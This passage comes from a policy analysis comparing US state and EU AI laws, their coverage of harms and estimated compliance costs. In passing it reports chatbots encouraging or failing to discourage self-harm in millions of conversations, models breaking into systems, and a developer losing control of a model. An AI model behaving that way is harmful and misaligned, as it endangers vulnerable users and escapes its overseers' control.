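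The state's rules may restore some of what the statute removed. The August draft would have required deployers to state the principal reasons "with specificity", according to Mondaq's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules For Its AI And Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026). The October draft would have given a company 45 days to complete a human review. If the company took all 30 days to explain a refusal and all 45 to review it, a rejected rental applicant would wait at least 75 days for an answer. By then someone else would probably be living in the apartment, since neither law requires the landlord to hold it for her.

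Either law gives her broadly similar help with a simple mistake like this. The laws differ much more if the tool is biased. Suppose it matches Hispanic names badly, so that Hispanic applicants are refused because of other people's evictions twice as often as other applicants. She can't see that from her own refusal, but the developer could if it tested for it, and so could a large landlord with thousands of applications.

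The 2024 Act required both of them to look for the pattern, although this company might have been exempt from the impact assessment because of its size. The 2026 Act has no such requirement, so someone would have to discover the pattern later. A victim can still sue under Colorado's existing discrimination law, but she or her lawyer must first suspect that a pattern exists.

### Final rules, but no enforcement yet

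The 2026 Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The attorney general's department adopted the detailed rules on 19 November 2026, after a hearing in October and hundreds of comments. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), the rules still needed a formal opinion from the attorney general and filing with the secretary of state, and would become final 20 days after publication.

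Much of the argument was about when a tool "materially influences" a decision. If the property manager said an employee had read the whole file and would have refused the woman anyway, the state would still presume under the drafts that the score had influenced the decision, because the employee saw it and it agreed with the outcome. The company could rebut this with evidence of independent judgement. Some speakers at the hearing wanted the test to depend on whether the decision-maker had relied on the tool, according to Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026). That would be fairer to careful companies. But a careless one could escape every duty by having someone click "confirm", unless it had to prove that the person had considered the case.

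The adopted rules close a similar gap in human review. A company that refuses a review as commercially unreasonable must support that claim with specific evidence, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). Relevant factors include the cost of the review and the possible harm to the person.

The xAI case will delay enforcement past January. A court order of 27 April (Chung (2026), in *Minute Order*), which both sides requested, bars Weiser from pursuing violations of the 2024 Act or its replacement that happen before the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction or within 14 days after the ruling. If the court rules on 1 March 2027, for example, he can never pursue a January violation under either law, even after enforcement begins.

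xAI has 28 days from the final adoption of the rules to ask for the injunction. Counted from 19 November, that is 17 December, though the period may start only when the rules become final. The company would probably have to rewrite its complaint, because the duty of care and the diversity exemption no longer exist. The Justice Department's equal-protection claim has lost most of its target. xAI could still object to the compulsory disclosures.

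Even without the lawsuit, enforcement might be limited. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take two fifths of one extra employee's time. Individuals can't sue under the Act. Companies get 60 days to fix a violation if the attorney general thinks a fix is possible, unless they broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. This grace period will no longer be available after it expires in 2030. Adam Burrows of the investment firm Range Ventures thought that unfair to start-ups founded later, because they would be just as unsure of the rules.

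### Did the 2024 Act cost too much?

Critics of the 2024 Act called it burdensome and impractical, which is partly plausible. If 500 employers had bought the same CV tool, each of the larger ones would have needed its own impact assessment, and these would mostly have described the same software. It would have been cheaper to put more of the work on the developer, as the EU does.

Nobody measured the cost of complying with the law because no firm ever had to comply, though some spent money preparing. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) mentions that the law's defence for firms with a recognised framework had shaped many compliance budgets. That spending is a loss, but it resulted partly from Colorado passing the law and then replacing it.

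The same gap exists under the new law. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) complained that the state had published no quantitative analysis of what its rules would cost businesses. He asked for one, and for at least 12 months to comply. His request for an analysis is reasonable, but the predictions that helped to get the 2024 Act replaced needed the same support. No one measured that Act's benefits either, such as how many biased tools its assessments would have caught.

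Rodriguez blamed industry money and federal pressure, an explanation that is only partly convincing. The lawsuits may have made legislators hurry, but they can't have determined the new law's content, because the working group published its draft before xAI sued. Trump's order came before the draft, but Polis had wanted changes since the day he signed the Act. The working group's consumer advocates also defended the compromise. Adam Fox of the Colorado Consumer Health Initiative told legislators that all sides had made concessions, though his side was bargaining with a governor who already wanted a weaker law.

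Lawyers and commentators disagree about how much Colorado gave up. Jones Walker had called it the clearest example of a worldwide retreat from AI regulation, while PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) makes the opposite case in its title. PYMNTS has the better argument on coverage, since the law still applies to landlords, lenders and employers of every size, but Jones Walker has the better argument on prevention. Because Colorado kept the broad coverage, the case is poor evidence that such coverage costs too much. It is better evidence that predicted costs can be enough to make lawmakers remove a law's most demanding duties.

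### Texas and Connecticut

Texas legislators narrowed their law before they passed it. An early bill resembled Colorado's law, with duties for developers and deployers of high-risk systems. Governor Greg Abbott signed the final version, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), in June 2025, and it has applied since January 2026. It mainly bans a short list of deliberate abuses. For example, a company may not develop or use AI with the intent to discriminate illegally, and unequal results alone don't prove intent.

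This puts very little burden on an honest company, but it would do almost nothing for the woman in the rental example. TRAIGA doesn't require a private landlord in Texas to tell her that software scored her, or to let her correct the eviction record. If the tool were biased, the landlord would be in breach only if someone had intended the bias. Bias that a model picks up from old records is rarely deliberate, so she would have to rely on federal housing and credit-reporting law.

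Connecticut, by contrast, enacted a broad AI law, SB 5, in 2026 despite industry opposition, after such bills had failed there in 2024 and 2025. According to Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, the state's CART Act has also required employers since 1 October 2026 to disclose whether AI was involved in mass layoffs when they give the advance notice that federal law requires. Industry opposition alone therefore doesn't explain why Colorado's Act failed. Colorado's governor, who had to sign it, and attorney general, who had to enforce it, also had doubts about it.

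## Which harms each kind of law reaches

Under Colorado's new law, the woman refused an apartment in Denver can ask for an explanation, but SB 53 doesn't help her. SB 53 would matter a great deal if a frontier model taught someone to make a biological weapon, which Colorado's law doesn't address. The table compares the laws on six harms as if every law already applied, although Colorado's Act starts on 1 January 2027 and the EU's high-risk rules in December 2027. The EU's bans and high-risk rules share a column because both depend mainly on what a system is for.

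| Harm | EU bans and high-risk rules | EU model rules | SB 53 | Colorado's 2026 Act | What people get |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring tool | Before sale and in use | Barely | No | Before and after the decision | EU: a tool its maker has checked for bias, and notice of its use. Colorado: reasons, corrected data and perhaps a human review |
| Chatbot encourages a teenager's self-harm | Perhaps, through two bans | Mostly after harm | No | No | EU: a report to the AI Office |
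| AI-made intimate images | Before sale and in use | Perhaps | No | No | EU: fewer such tools on sale |
| Large AI-assisted cyberattack | No | Before release and after harm | Before release, and after a catastrophe | No | EU: tests and safeguards. California: a public framework that the developer must follow |
| Help with a biological weapon | No | Before release and after harm | Before release, and after a catastrophe | No | The same |
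| Developer loses control of a model | No | Before release and after an incident | Before release, and after a death or injury | No | The same, plus reports that go to officials |

None of these rules gives an injured person a right to compensation. Colorado's law offers individuals the most, an explanation and a review, but only for decisions such as hiring or housing.

The EU's high-risk rules help a little in the cyberattack case, because they require an AI system that helps run a power grid to resist manipulation. This protects one possible target but doesn't stop a model from helping the attacker. In the last three rows, the danger comes from what the model can do, whatever its intended use, so rules based on intended use do little to prevent it.

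Neither approach clearly covers the self-harm case. Talking to a teenager about his feelings isn't one of the EU's listed high-risk uses. A regulator could invoke the bans on manipulation and on exploiting age-related vulnerabilities, but it would have to show that the chatbot did one of these things and that this caused, or was reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Under the EU's model rules, a developer that signed the code of practice must report such a death to the AI Office. But Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that the authorities that receive such reports have no mandate to publish them.

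SB 53's threshold for deaths and serious injuries is more than 50 in a single incident. If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides over a year, they would presumably count as 60 separate incidents, each well below the threshold. If a chatbot helped a gunman plan a massacre that killed 60 people at once, the law would probably still not apply, because ordinary guns aren't among the weapons it lists and a human would be in charge of the attack.

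### The harms people report

The AI Incident Database, a public collection built mainly from news stories, added 148 incidents between May and July 2026. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) sorts them by theme. Scams and impersonation form the largest group, with 27 incidents, while political influence has 25 and errors in court filings and other formal records have 19. Another 12 involve sexual images, and 11 involve chatbots and self-harm, violence or similar dangers.

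The 11 incidents about AI agents and cybersecurity are closest to what frontier laws cover, though none approached the scale that SB 53 requires. The 13 incidents about public bodies' automated decisions or about jobs, pricing and profiling are closest to what Colorado's law covers. Both kinds of law would therefore leave out most of the incidents in this batch.

Scams are the clearest example of a harm that both kinds of law miss. In one reported case, a caller used what seemed to be an AI copy of a daughter's voice to extort $13,000 from a man in Washington. The EU requires deployers to disclose deepfakes, but a criminal will ignore that rule, and the loss is far below the $1 billion damage threshold in narrow frontier laws.

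Atherton, who edits the database, warns against using the groups to judge how often each kind of harm occurs. For example, the batch contains many incidents from Kosovo because he searched for older local reports there. He told TIME that news coverage captures only a fraction of the harm people experience.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which uses a language model to label the database's incidents, puts 5 percent in the EU's banned tier, 26 percent in its high-risk tier and the other 69 percent below both. These labels are rough. According to the initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts labelled ten incidents and agreed only moderately on the EU tier. Four of the eight models in the same test matched the experts' joint answers less often than chance, and the best model caught up with the experts only after the researchers rewrote its instructions.

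None of these sources sorts incidents by training computation, so it is harder to tell how reported harms divide between frontier and smaller systems. Company names are a poor substitute because the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, an older page, lists the developer as unknown in almost half of all incidents.

Still, frontier developers appear often in AI incident databases. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined three databases and counted 9,001 incidents since 2016. They linked OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission except Alphabet, Google's parent. They note that the databases overrepresent large companies in English-speaking countries, so these counts partly reflect how well known the companies are.

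If the pattern is roughly right, the usual criticism of frontier laws explains only part of what they miss. Critics say a compute threshold misses the small systems that do everyday damage, which is true of many hiring tools. The maker of ChatGPT is well above the threshold, but SB 53 gives it no duty concerning a conversation with a suicidal teenager. That gap comes from the law's definition of harm, so lowering the threshold wouldn't close it.

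### Why rising counts can mislead

The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. Mengesha and colleagues explain that such a count can rise because journalists report more cases, more people use AI, or each use does more harm, so the rise doesn't prove that AI became more dangerous.

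They tried to separate these for chatbots and self-harm in the United States. Using OpenAI's published figures and estimates of chatbot use, they estimated that people sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The chatbot encouraged the person, or failed to discourage them, in about 2.4 million and 4 million of these. The share of bad responses was therefore:

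2024: 2.4 ÷ 4 = 60 percent

2025: 4 ÷ 12 = 33 percent

The total rose by two thirds while the rate nearly halved. The AI Incident Database had only two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, so it is almost useless for judging the scale of the problem.

These rough estimates assume that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT and that teenagers are like adults. The second assumption is doubtful for apps built around fictional companions. The group's calculation gives only a 59 percent chance that use grew while harm per conversation fell. Even so, 4 million bad responses in a year is a large number for a harm that neither SB 53 nor Colorado's Act covers.

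### Evidence on severe harms

Counts of past incidents are even weaker evidence about disasters that may happen only once. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the chance of an AI-assisted attack killing 10,000 people were 0.5 percent a year. The expected toll would be:

0.005 × 10,000 = 50 deaths a year

If the chance of an attack of the kind frontier laws aim to prevent were 0.5 percent a year, the chance of ten years passing without one would be 0.995^10, or about 95 percent. We would therefore expect to see no attacks in that time whether or not the danger is real. Nobody knows the true probability, so supporters of frontier laws can't prove their case with this calculation either.

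The evidence for severe risks has to come from tests and near misses. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) acknowledged that even advocates of frontier rules agreed the harms those rules address had not yet occurred. The absence of such harms is now less reassuring for cyberattacks and loss of control. In 2026, Anthropic restricted its Mythos model because of the model's hacking ability, and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Neither case caused mass casualties, but both make the routes to serious harm more plausible.

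The US government responded to Mythos with both voluntary and compulsory measures. CSIS reports that an executive order in June only invited companies to give officials access to models before release. That same month, the government used export controls to block non-US citizens from accessing Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. It was able to restrict these models without a frontier law and before any catastrophe.

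There is less public evidence about biological weapons. In a 2025 index cited by CSIS, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, found that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for abilities linked to biological or cyber terrorism. Outsiders can't judge a danger well if most developers publish little about it, which is a reason to want the disclosures that frontier laws require.

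Incident databases are also poorly suited to recording problems inside a laboratory. The MIT group classifies only 2 percent of reported incidents as happening before a system's release, perhaps partly because journalists seldom learn about failed tests.

### The suits against OpenAI

Supporters of narrow laws don't claim that SB 53 protects job applicants or teenagers. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* describes frontier rules as a layer on top of more targeted rules in areas such as housing and consumer protection. Regulators who already understand discrimination can handle biased software, while the frontier law covers dangers that only the most capable models create.

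Recent lawsuits give this answer some support. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe but designed it in ways that exposed children and other vulnerable people to serious risks (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*).

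The eight states suing OpenAI rely mainly on consumer protection and public nuisance law. Nebraska also cites a law on designing online services for children, according to Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. None of the eight is among the three states with frontier laws. Florida had already sued in June. Florida's claims include product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026).

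General law can also provide remedies that the frontier laws lack. The eight states want penalties, damages, the profits OpenAI made from young users who were harmed, and court orders changing how ChatGPT treats them. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that they also want to stop the company from developing models that can improve themselves, unless it can ensure the models are aligned with human values. A judge may well decide that this last demand goes far beyond consumer protection.

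According to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*, OpenAI replied that it has age-specific protections, including parental controls and break reminders, and will keep improving them. In August it had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger safeguards around suicide and sexual conversations. Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures* notes that the allegations may concern events before that change. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

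The suits also came after the harm had occurred. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, to ask for safety testing, recall procedures and clear warnings. The Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Joins Bipartisan Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) lists the deaths that the letter linked to chatbots, including the suicides of a 14-year-old and a 16-year-old. The attorneys general asked the companies to commit to changes by 16 January 2026, but the letter couldn't compel them. A statute could have required the same safeguards before those teenagers started using the chatbots.

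### What happened at Character.AI

Character.AI, an app where people talk to invented characters, shows another limit of relying on lawsuits. One of the teenagers in the attorneys general's letter was Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died in 2024 after becoming attached to one of the app's chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued. In January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle her case and others like it, according to IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm*.

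With a settlement, a family can be paid sooner and avoid a trial. But no court then rules on whether a chatbot's maker is responsible for such a death, so the next family has to argue the point again.

On 12 October 2026 the company filed for bankruptcy, listing assets and debts of between $50 million and $100 million each. A right to compensation is worth much less against a company that can't pay its debts. A frontier law wouldn't have helped, since a company of that size very probably earned far less than SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold. Yet the company had 45 million monthly users in 2025, according to a figure cited by Mengesha and colleagues.

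The bankruptcy then created a new harm, because the company planned to auction its platform on 1 December along with the private chats from more than 21 million US accounts. Minors had registered more than 2.1 million of these accounts, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). Legal Reader's *States Challenge Proposed Character.AI Data Sale* reports that the lead bidder offered $10 million and wouldn't reveal its backer.

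In this case, existing law at least allowed officials to act before the damage was done. A coalition of 42 attorneys general asked the bankruptcy court to reject the sale or exclude children's chats from it, citing privacy law and the company's promise not to sell personal information. They could do so because a bankruptcy sale is public and needs a judge's approval, whereas a company can weaken a chatbot's safeguards quietly and without such approval.

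### Laws against a single harm

States have also passed laws that each deal with one problem. California's Companion Chatbots Act has applied since January 2026. As passed in 2025, it requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and lets people injured by a violation sue. It covers the case that SB 53 and Colorado's Act leave out, and applies before anyone gets hurt, regardless of the model's size. More chatbot safety laws, in California, Colorado, New York and Connecticut, are due to start on 1 January 2027, according to Qazinform's *Character.AI data sale faces growing opposition from U.S. states* (2026).

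Which harms this approach reaches depends heavily on how the law is worded. The National Law Review reports that Texas's law, TRAIGA, bans AI that someone develops or deploys to "intentionally encourage" self-harm. The ban would probably not cover a chatbot that agrees with a depressed user because its designers wanted it to be pleasant. Connecticut put several narrow rules into one statute, with separate parts on companion chatbots, hiring software, AI-made content and whistleblowers at frontier developers. The statute covers more of the six harms than SB 53 or Colorado's Act, without using one general test for risk.

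Europe and the United States differ most clearly on AI-generated intimate images. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned the sale, supply and use of AI systems that generate such images of people without their explicit consent, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Allmendinger and colleagues put the maximum fine for banned practices at €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, more than double the limit for breaking the high-risk rules.

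A ban suits tools that make fake nudes of real people better than the high-risk tier would, because documentation can't make such a tool acceptable. The ban is effectively a single-harm law inside a risk-tiered one. It can keep these tools off the market, but it doesn't help a girl whose classmates have already shared a fake nude of her to get the image removed or receive compensation.

American law concentrates more on the person who publishes the image. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones. Atherton's list includes two men accused under it, one over hundreds of albums. Texas can also act against the tool's maker, but only if the maker's sole intent was to produce illegal images. A company whose general image generator had weak safeguards could easily deny that this was its sole intent.

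State officials can still investigate such a company under other laws. Arizona did so after reports that people had used the chatbot Grok to create sexual images of children, according to the Arizona Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Mayes Announces Investigation into X’s AI Chatbot*. The OpenAI suits also followed reports of harm.

### Who holds the proof

People who want broader AI laws reply that a right to sue is of little use without evidence. Hiring discrimination is the best example. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for a job, and a tool shortlists 60 of the men (12 percent) and 40 of the women (8 percent). The employer could find this difference in minutes. A rejected woman knows only that she was rejected, which isn't evidence of discrimination, since 440 of the men were rejected too.

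A job applicant may not know that software was involved in the decision. Atherton's list includes an allegation that tools from the hiring-software company Eightfold secretly scored applicants for employers. Colorado's notices and the EU's bias checks make it more likely that somebody will detect a pattern of bias, though they don't guarantee that an applicant would win in court.

In chatbot cases, a family may find the whole conversation on a teenager's phone, which is much more evidence than a rejected job applicant gets, but it won't find the company's test results or the warnings staff gave before release. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) argues that outsiders can't analyse failures or hold developers accountable while incident records stay inside companies, which have poor incentives to share them.

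Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to the National Law Review. The victim still has to prove the other elements of the claim.

Lawsuits sometimes change products for everyone, so the reply can be overstated. Allmendinger and colleagues mention that Meta shut down Facebook's face-recognition system in November 2021, eight months after a court approved a $650 million settlement in an Illinois privacy case. If the eight states win the orders they want, future ChatGPT users would benefit too.

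### Harms that give nobody a claim

The argument that other laws cover the harms narrow regulation leaves out is weakest where no particular person can sue. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the risks companies had disclosed to investors. The companies' filings mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67 percent of system failures but only 2 percent of harms to society, such as disinformation and damage to the news media.

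The group's explanation is that companies disclose what may cost them money, and harms spread across the public rarely give any individual a legal claim. Filings are an indirect measure of those costs, since a company might not disclose a cost it faces. But the difference between 67 and 2 percent is large, and it held when the group compared different harms within the same companies.

One of their examples is from Turkey, where changes to Google's search algorithms in 2024 cut traffic to independent news sites by 60 to 80 percent. The sites might have a case under competition law, but readers who lost a source of news do not. Ranking search results isn't a high-risk use under the EU's law or a consequential decision under Colorado's, and the loss falls far short of SB 53's definition of a catastrophe.

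## What compliance is estimated to cost

A law that covers more harms usually puts duties on more firms, and those duties cost money. The ten-person firm with the CV tool would spend staff time on documents and testing. A maker of medical AI would also pay an outside assessor. Either could lose sales if compliance delayed its product. Either might also pay lawyers to work out what "appropriate" accuracy means, or drop a product if the lawyers were unsure.

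Staff time is the easiest of these costs to estimate, and most published figures leave out delay and legal uncertainty because they are the hardest. Most figures are also forecasts. No provider has to meet the EU's high-risk rules until December 2027, so nobody can yet report a full year's spending on compliance with them.

### The study behind the EU's figures

The main estimate for the high-risk rules comes from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), which the think tank CEPS led under contract to the European Commission. The study lists the tasks each requirement would create and estimates how long they would take. It prices an hour of work at €32, a Eurostat figure for the information and communication sector, and assumes an AI system that costs €170,000 to develop.

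| Requirement | Cost for one system |
|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documents and record-keeping | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 |
| Total | €29,277 |

The total compliance cost is about 17 percent of the development cost. Firms would do some of this work without a law, because most customers want accurate tools, and they would get faster with practice. Renda and colleagues therefore expected the cost to be about 36 percent lower by 2025, or roughly €18,700.

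The quality management system costs far more. A firm without one would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set it up and take its first product through assessment, then €71,400 a year to maintain it. These figures come largely from two interviews with Koen Cobbaert, a health software expert at Philips, who described a company with 100 employees launching a medical device. Six of the 11 people who gave written feedback at a workshop thought his figures were the most realistic. Most of the experts consulted thought €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists.

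Cobbaert's device maker needs outside auditors, whereas the CV firm can assess itself. Renda and colleagues give a formula for adjusting his figures to smaller firms:

total cost = fixed cost + variable cost × (employees ÷ 100)

Excluding outside audits, this comes to about €130,000 to €185,000 in the first year for a firm with ten employees. Between a third and a half of that is the salary of one full-time compliance officer. A ten-person firm would probably give the job to an employee who has other duties, and the simplified quality system now available to small firms under the Omnibus should reduce the cost further.

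However, the study leaves out fees for outside lawyers and consultants, and it doesn't estimate the cost of launching late. A start-up without its own lawyer may worry about those two costs most.

Firms have reported spending less to comply with the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. In a 2019 survey that Renda and colleagues cite, 51 percent of small businesses had spent between €1,000 and €50,000, and 18 percent had spent more. The comparison is loose because most of those businesses didn't have to build a quality management system.

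### The Commission's lower figure

The European Commission's *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence* used the CEPS study but estimated a much lower cost. It puts the cost of meeting the requirements at €6,000 to €7,000 per system, plus €3,000 to €7,500 if an outside body checks it. The Commission assumed that competent firms would test for accuracy anyway, and it counted human oversight as a cost to the customer of €5,000 to €8,000 a year.

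It also left out the cost of setting up a quality management system. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff said that most companies making AI systems already had one, so including the cost would be "misleading". In *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act?* (2021), Haataja and Bryson warn readers to treat the Commission's assessment and the CEPS study as separate sources because of such omissions.

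The Commission's assumption is reasonable for a medical device manufacturer, which needs a quality system under other laws, but doubtful for a new software company. In the *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022), which the German initiative appliedAI ran with AI associations in several countries, one French start-up said it couldn't estimate its costs. It had four people, none of them responsible for quality.

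Critics of the Act, by contrast, overestimated its cost. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wrote in 2021 that the Act would cost the European economy more than €30 billion by 2025, and a small business with one high-risk product up to €400,000. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) objects that the €30 billion figure applies the 17 percent to all spending on AI, although the main duties cover only high-risk systems. That objection is correct and invalidates the €30 billion estimate.

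CEPS also calls the €400,000 figure too high, but on weaker grounds. Its own study estimates first-year costs of up to €401,450 for a firm with 100 employees and no quality system. The Center for Data Innovation was wrong only if it let readers take this upper limit for a typical cost.

### How many systems are high-risk?

The total cost to the economy rises in proportion to the share of AI that is high-risk. Renda and colleagues assumed 10 percent and projected that the five requirements would cost Europe €726 million in 2025. At 5 percent the same calculation gives €363 million, and at 33 percent about €2.4 billion.

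The Commission expected 5 to 15 percent of AI applications to be high-risk. In the appliedAI survey, 33 to 50 percent of 113 start-ups classed their main product as high-risk. They judged their products against a 2022 draft of the Act, before any official guidelines existed. The organisations that ran the survey opposed the draft and wrote that Europe would be limiting its own power to innovate.

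*Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a newer and more careful study by the appliedAI Institute for Europe, collected 2,451 uses of AI by 628 German start-ups. The Bavarian digital ministry funded it. A language model sorted the uses into the Act's tiers, and legal experts reviewed the results. The study couldn't classify 69 of the start-ups. Of the other 559, it classed 142 (25.4 percent) as high-risk.

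The institute concludes that the Commission's range doesn't apply to German start-ups, but the two estimates conflict much less than they appear to. The Commission counted applications, while the institute counted companies and classed each one by its riskiest use. If each of the 142 companies had only one high-risk use, about 6 percent of the 2,451 uses would be high-risk, which is within the Commission's range. The true share is probably higher, since some companies will have several high-risk uses.

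The share of applications matters for costs that recur with each new system, such as documentation. A company sets up a quality management system only once, so the share of companies matters more for that cost. The Commission's figure of 5 to 15 percent is a share of applications, so it would be a poor estimate of how many start-ups have to pay for a quality management system.

### What the Omnibus might save

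In its November 2025 proposal to the European Parliament and Council, the Commission estimated that the Digital Omnibus on AI would save about €297 million to €433 million. Eunews (2025) reports that simpler documentation and similar relief for smaller companies would account for at least €225 million a year. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) gives a much larger figure, up to €5 billion by 2029, but it covers a whole package of changes to digital laws.

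These numbers are hard to reconcile with the Commission's 2021 estimate that the high-risk requirements would cost businesses between €100 million and €500 million in total by 2025. If relief for smaller companies alone can save €225 million a year, then either the rules would have cost more than the Commission first thought, or the savings are overestimated. A larger AI market could explain part of the difference.

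The savings estimate also describes the proposal, and the final law gives firms less relief in places, such as the registration of exempt systems.

### What frontier developers might pay

Frontier laws cost less in total mainly because they cover so few companies. The Biden administration proposed that developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations report to the Commerce Department every quarter. The department expected this to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. California's officials expected new privacy rules on automated decisions to take each business a similar amount of time, 240 to 360 hours in the first year.

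*How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) reports forecasts of compliance hours for the federal and California rules. The work per company is much the same, but California's middle scenario covered 26,163 businesses, so the total would be at least 6.3 million hours, more than a thousand times the federal figure. The paper notes that three industry groups thought the federal forecast was much too low. Even if it were ten times too low, California's total would still be more than a hundred times as large.

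The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimates the cost of developing a model under EU rules. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, first worked out what a developer would have to invest in chips, other hardware, staff and energy. For a model trained with 10^26 operations this was about €2 billion. It then added up the extra work that the law would require:

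- €644,000 for five more staff to test the model for a little over five months
- €410,000 for outside evaluation, assuming that nine models in ten fail the first time and need a second round
- €360,000 for documentation and a quality management system

Together, these costs come to €1.41 million, or 0.07 percent of the investment. For a model trained with 10^24 operations, the cost is about €824,000, or 1.34 percent. The share falls as models get larger because the cost of chips rises much faster than the cost of testing.

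The percentages are low partly because The Future Society counted the full purchase price of the chips, which a developer can reuse. If five models shared the same hardware, compliance would cost about 0.3 percent of the investment in each model.

A bigger problem is that the estimate dates from December 2023 and covers a draft by the European Parliament, not the final Act or the code of practice. It therefore omits the cost of the code's incident reports, security measures and six-monthly updates to Model Reports. Its figure for a quality system, roughly €330,000, matches the top of Cobbaert's range, so the frontier estimate may be based on the same narrow evidence.

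The Future Society also wanted stricter rules and used the low percentages to argue for them, but it made several assumptions that worked against its case, such as that everyone would be paid a San Francisco salary. Even if costs were ten times as high, they would be only 0.7 percent of the investment in the largest model, so the conclusion would still hold.

Delay could change that conclusion. If a developer expected a new model to bring in an extra €1 billion a year, each week's delay would cost it about €19 million in revenue, more than 13 times the entire compliance estimate. Under the EU's code, a developer could face such a delay if it found an unacceptable risk shortly before release.

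*The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* (Rinehart, 2025) repeats a rough estimate that complying with New York's RAISE Act would take 1,070 to 2,810 hours of staff time in the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. Rinehart got these figures in June 2025, before the bill was rewritten, by asking several language models to read it. At $250 an hour, the highest figure comes to about $700,000, or 0.14 percent of the $500 million revenue threshold for the heaviest duties. The estimate doesn't cover the yearly audit that Illinois will require from 2028, which could easily cost more than the paperwork.

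### The same cost on different revenues

A simple formula shows how heavily such costs weigh on firms of different sizes:

burden = (fixed cost + cost per system × number of systems) ÷ revenue

Suppose the CV firm has revenue of €2 million. It spends €150,000 on a quality system and the person who runs it, and €20,000 on the requirements for its one product. Both amounts are close to the figures from Renda and colleagues. Its first-year burden is:

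(€150,000 + €20,000 × 1) ÷ €2 million = 8.5 percent

A software company with revenue of €2 billion sells 20 high-risk systems. Even if its fixed cost is ten times as high, its burden is:

(€1.5 million + €20,000 × 20) ÷ €2 billion = 0.095 percent

The small firm's cost is about 90 times as large as a share of revenue, and 8.5 percent of revenue could be its entire profit. If it already had a suitable quality system, the cost would drop to 1 percent. The Commission's assumption that most firms have one therefore matters more than any of its figures for individual requirements.

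Now take a frontier developer that also has revenue of €2 billion and releases four models a year. On The Future Society's figures, it pays €360,000 in fixed costs and about €1.05 million to test each model:

(€360,000 + €1.05 million × 4) ÷ €2 billion = 0.23 percent

This is more than twice the large software company's burden, because testing a frontier model is expensive, but it is still far smaller than the CV firm's.

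Revenue is a poor measure of what a laboratory can afford if it has one such model and only €20 million in revenue. The formula gives about 7 percent, almost as bad as for the CV firm, but the laboratory must have raised something like €2 billion to train the model.

### What the surveys can show

Sixty-three start-ups in the appliedAI survey estimated their own compliance costs. Half expected to pay between €160,000 and €330,000, and nearly a fifth expected to pay more. A German company that builds AI products to order feared the costs could put it out of business, since it might have to repeat the assessment for each project and didn't think its customers would pay for it.

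These answers agree well with the CEPS study, but they may not be independent of it. Most of the start-ups had read about the Act before the survey, and some may have repeated the published range. The survey is useful evidence of what worried founders in 2022, but none of them had yet complied with any of the Act's requirements.

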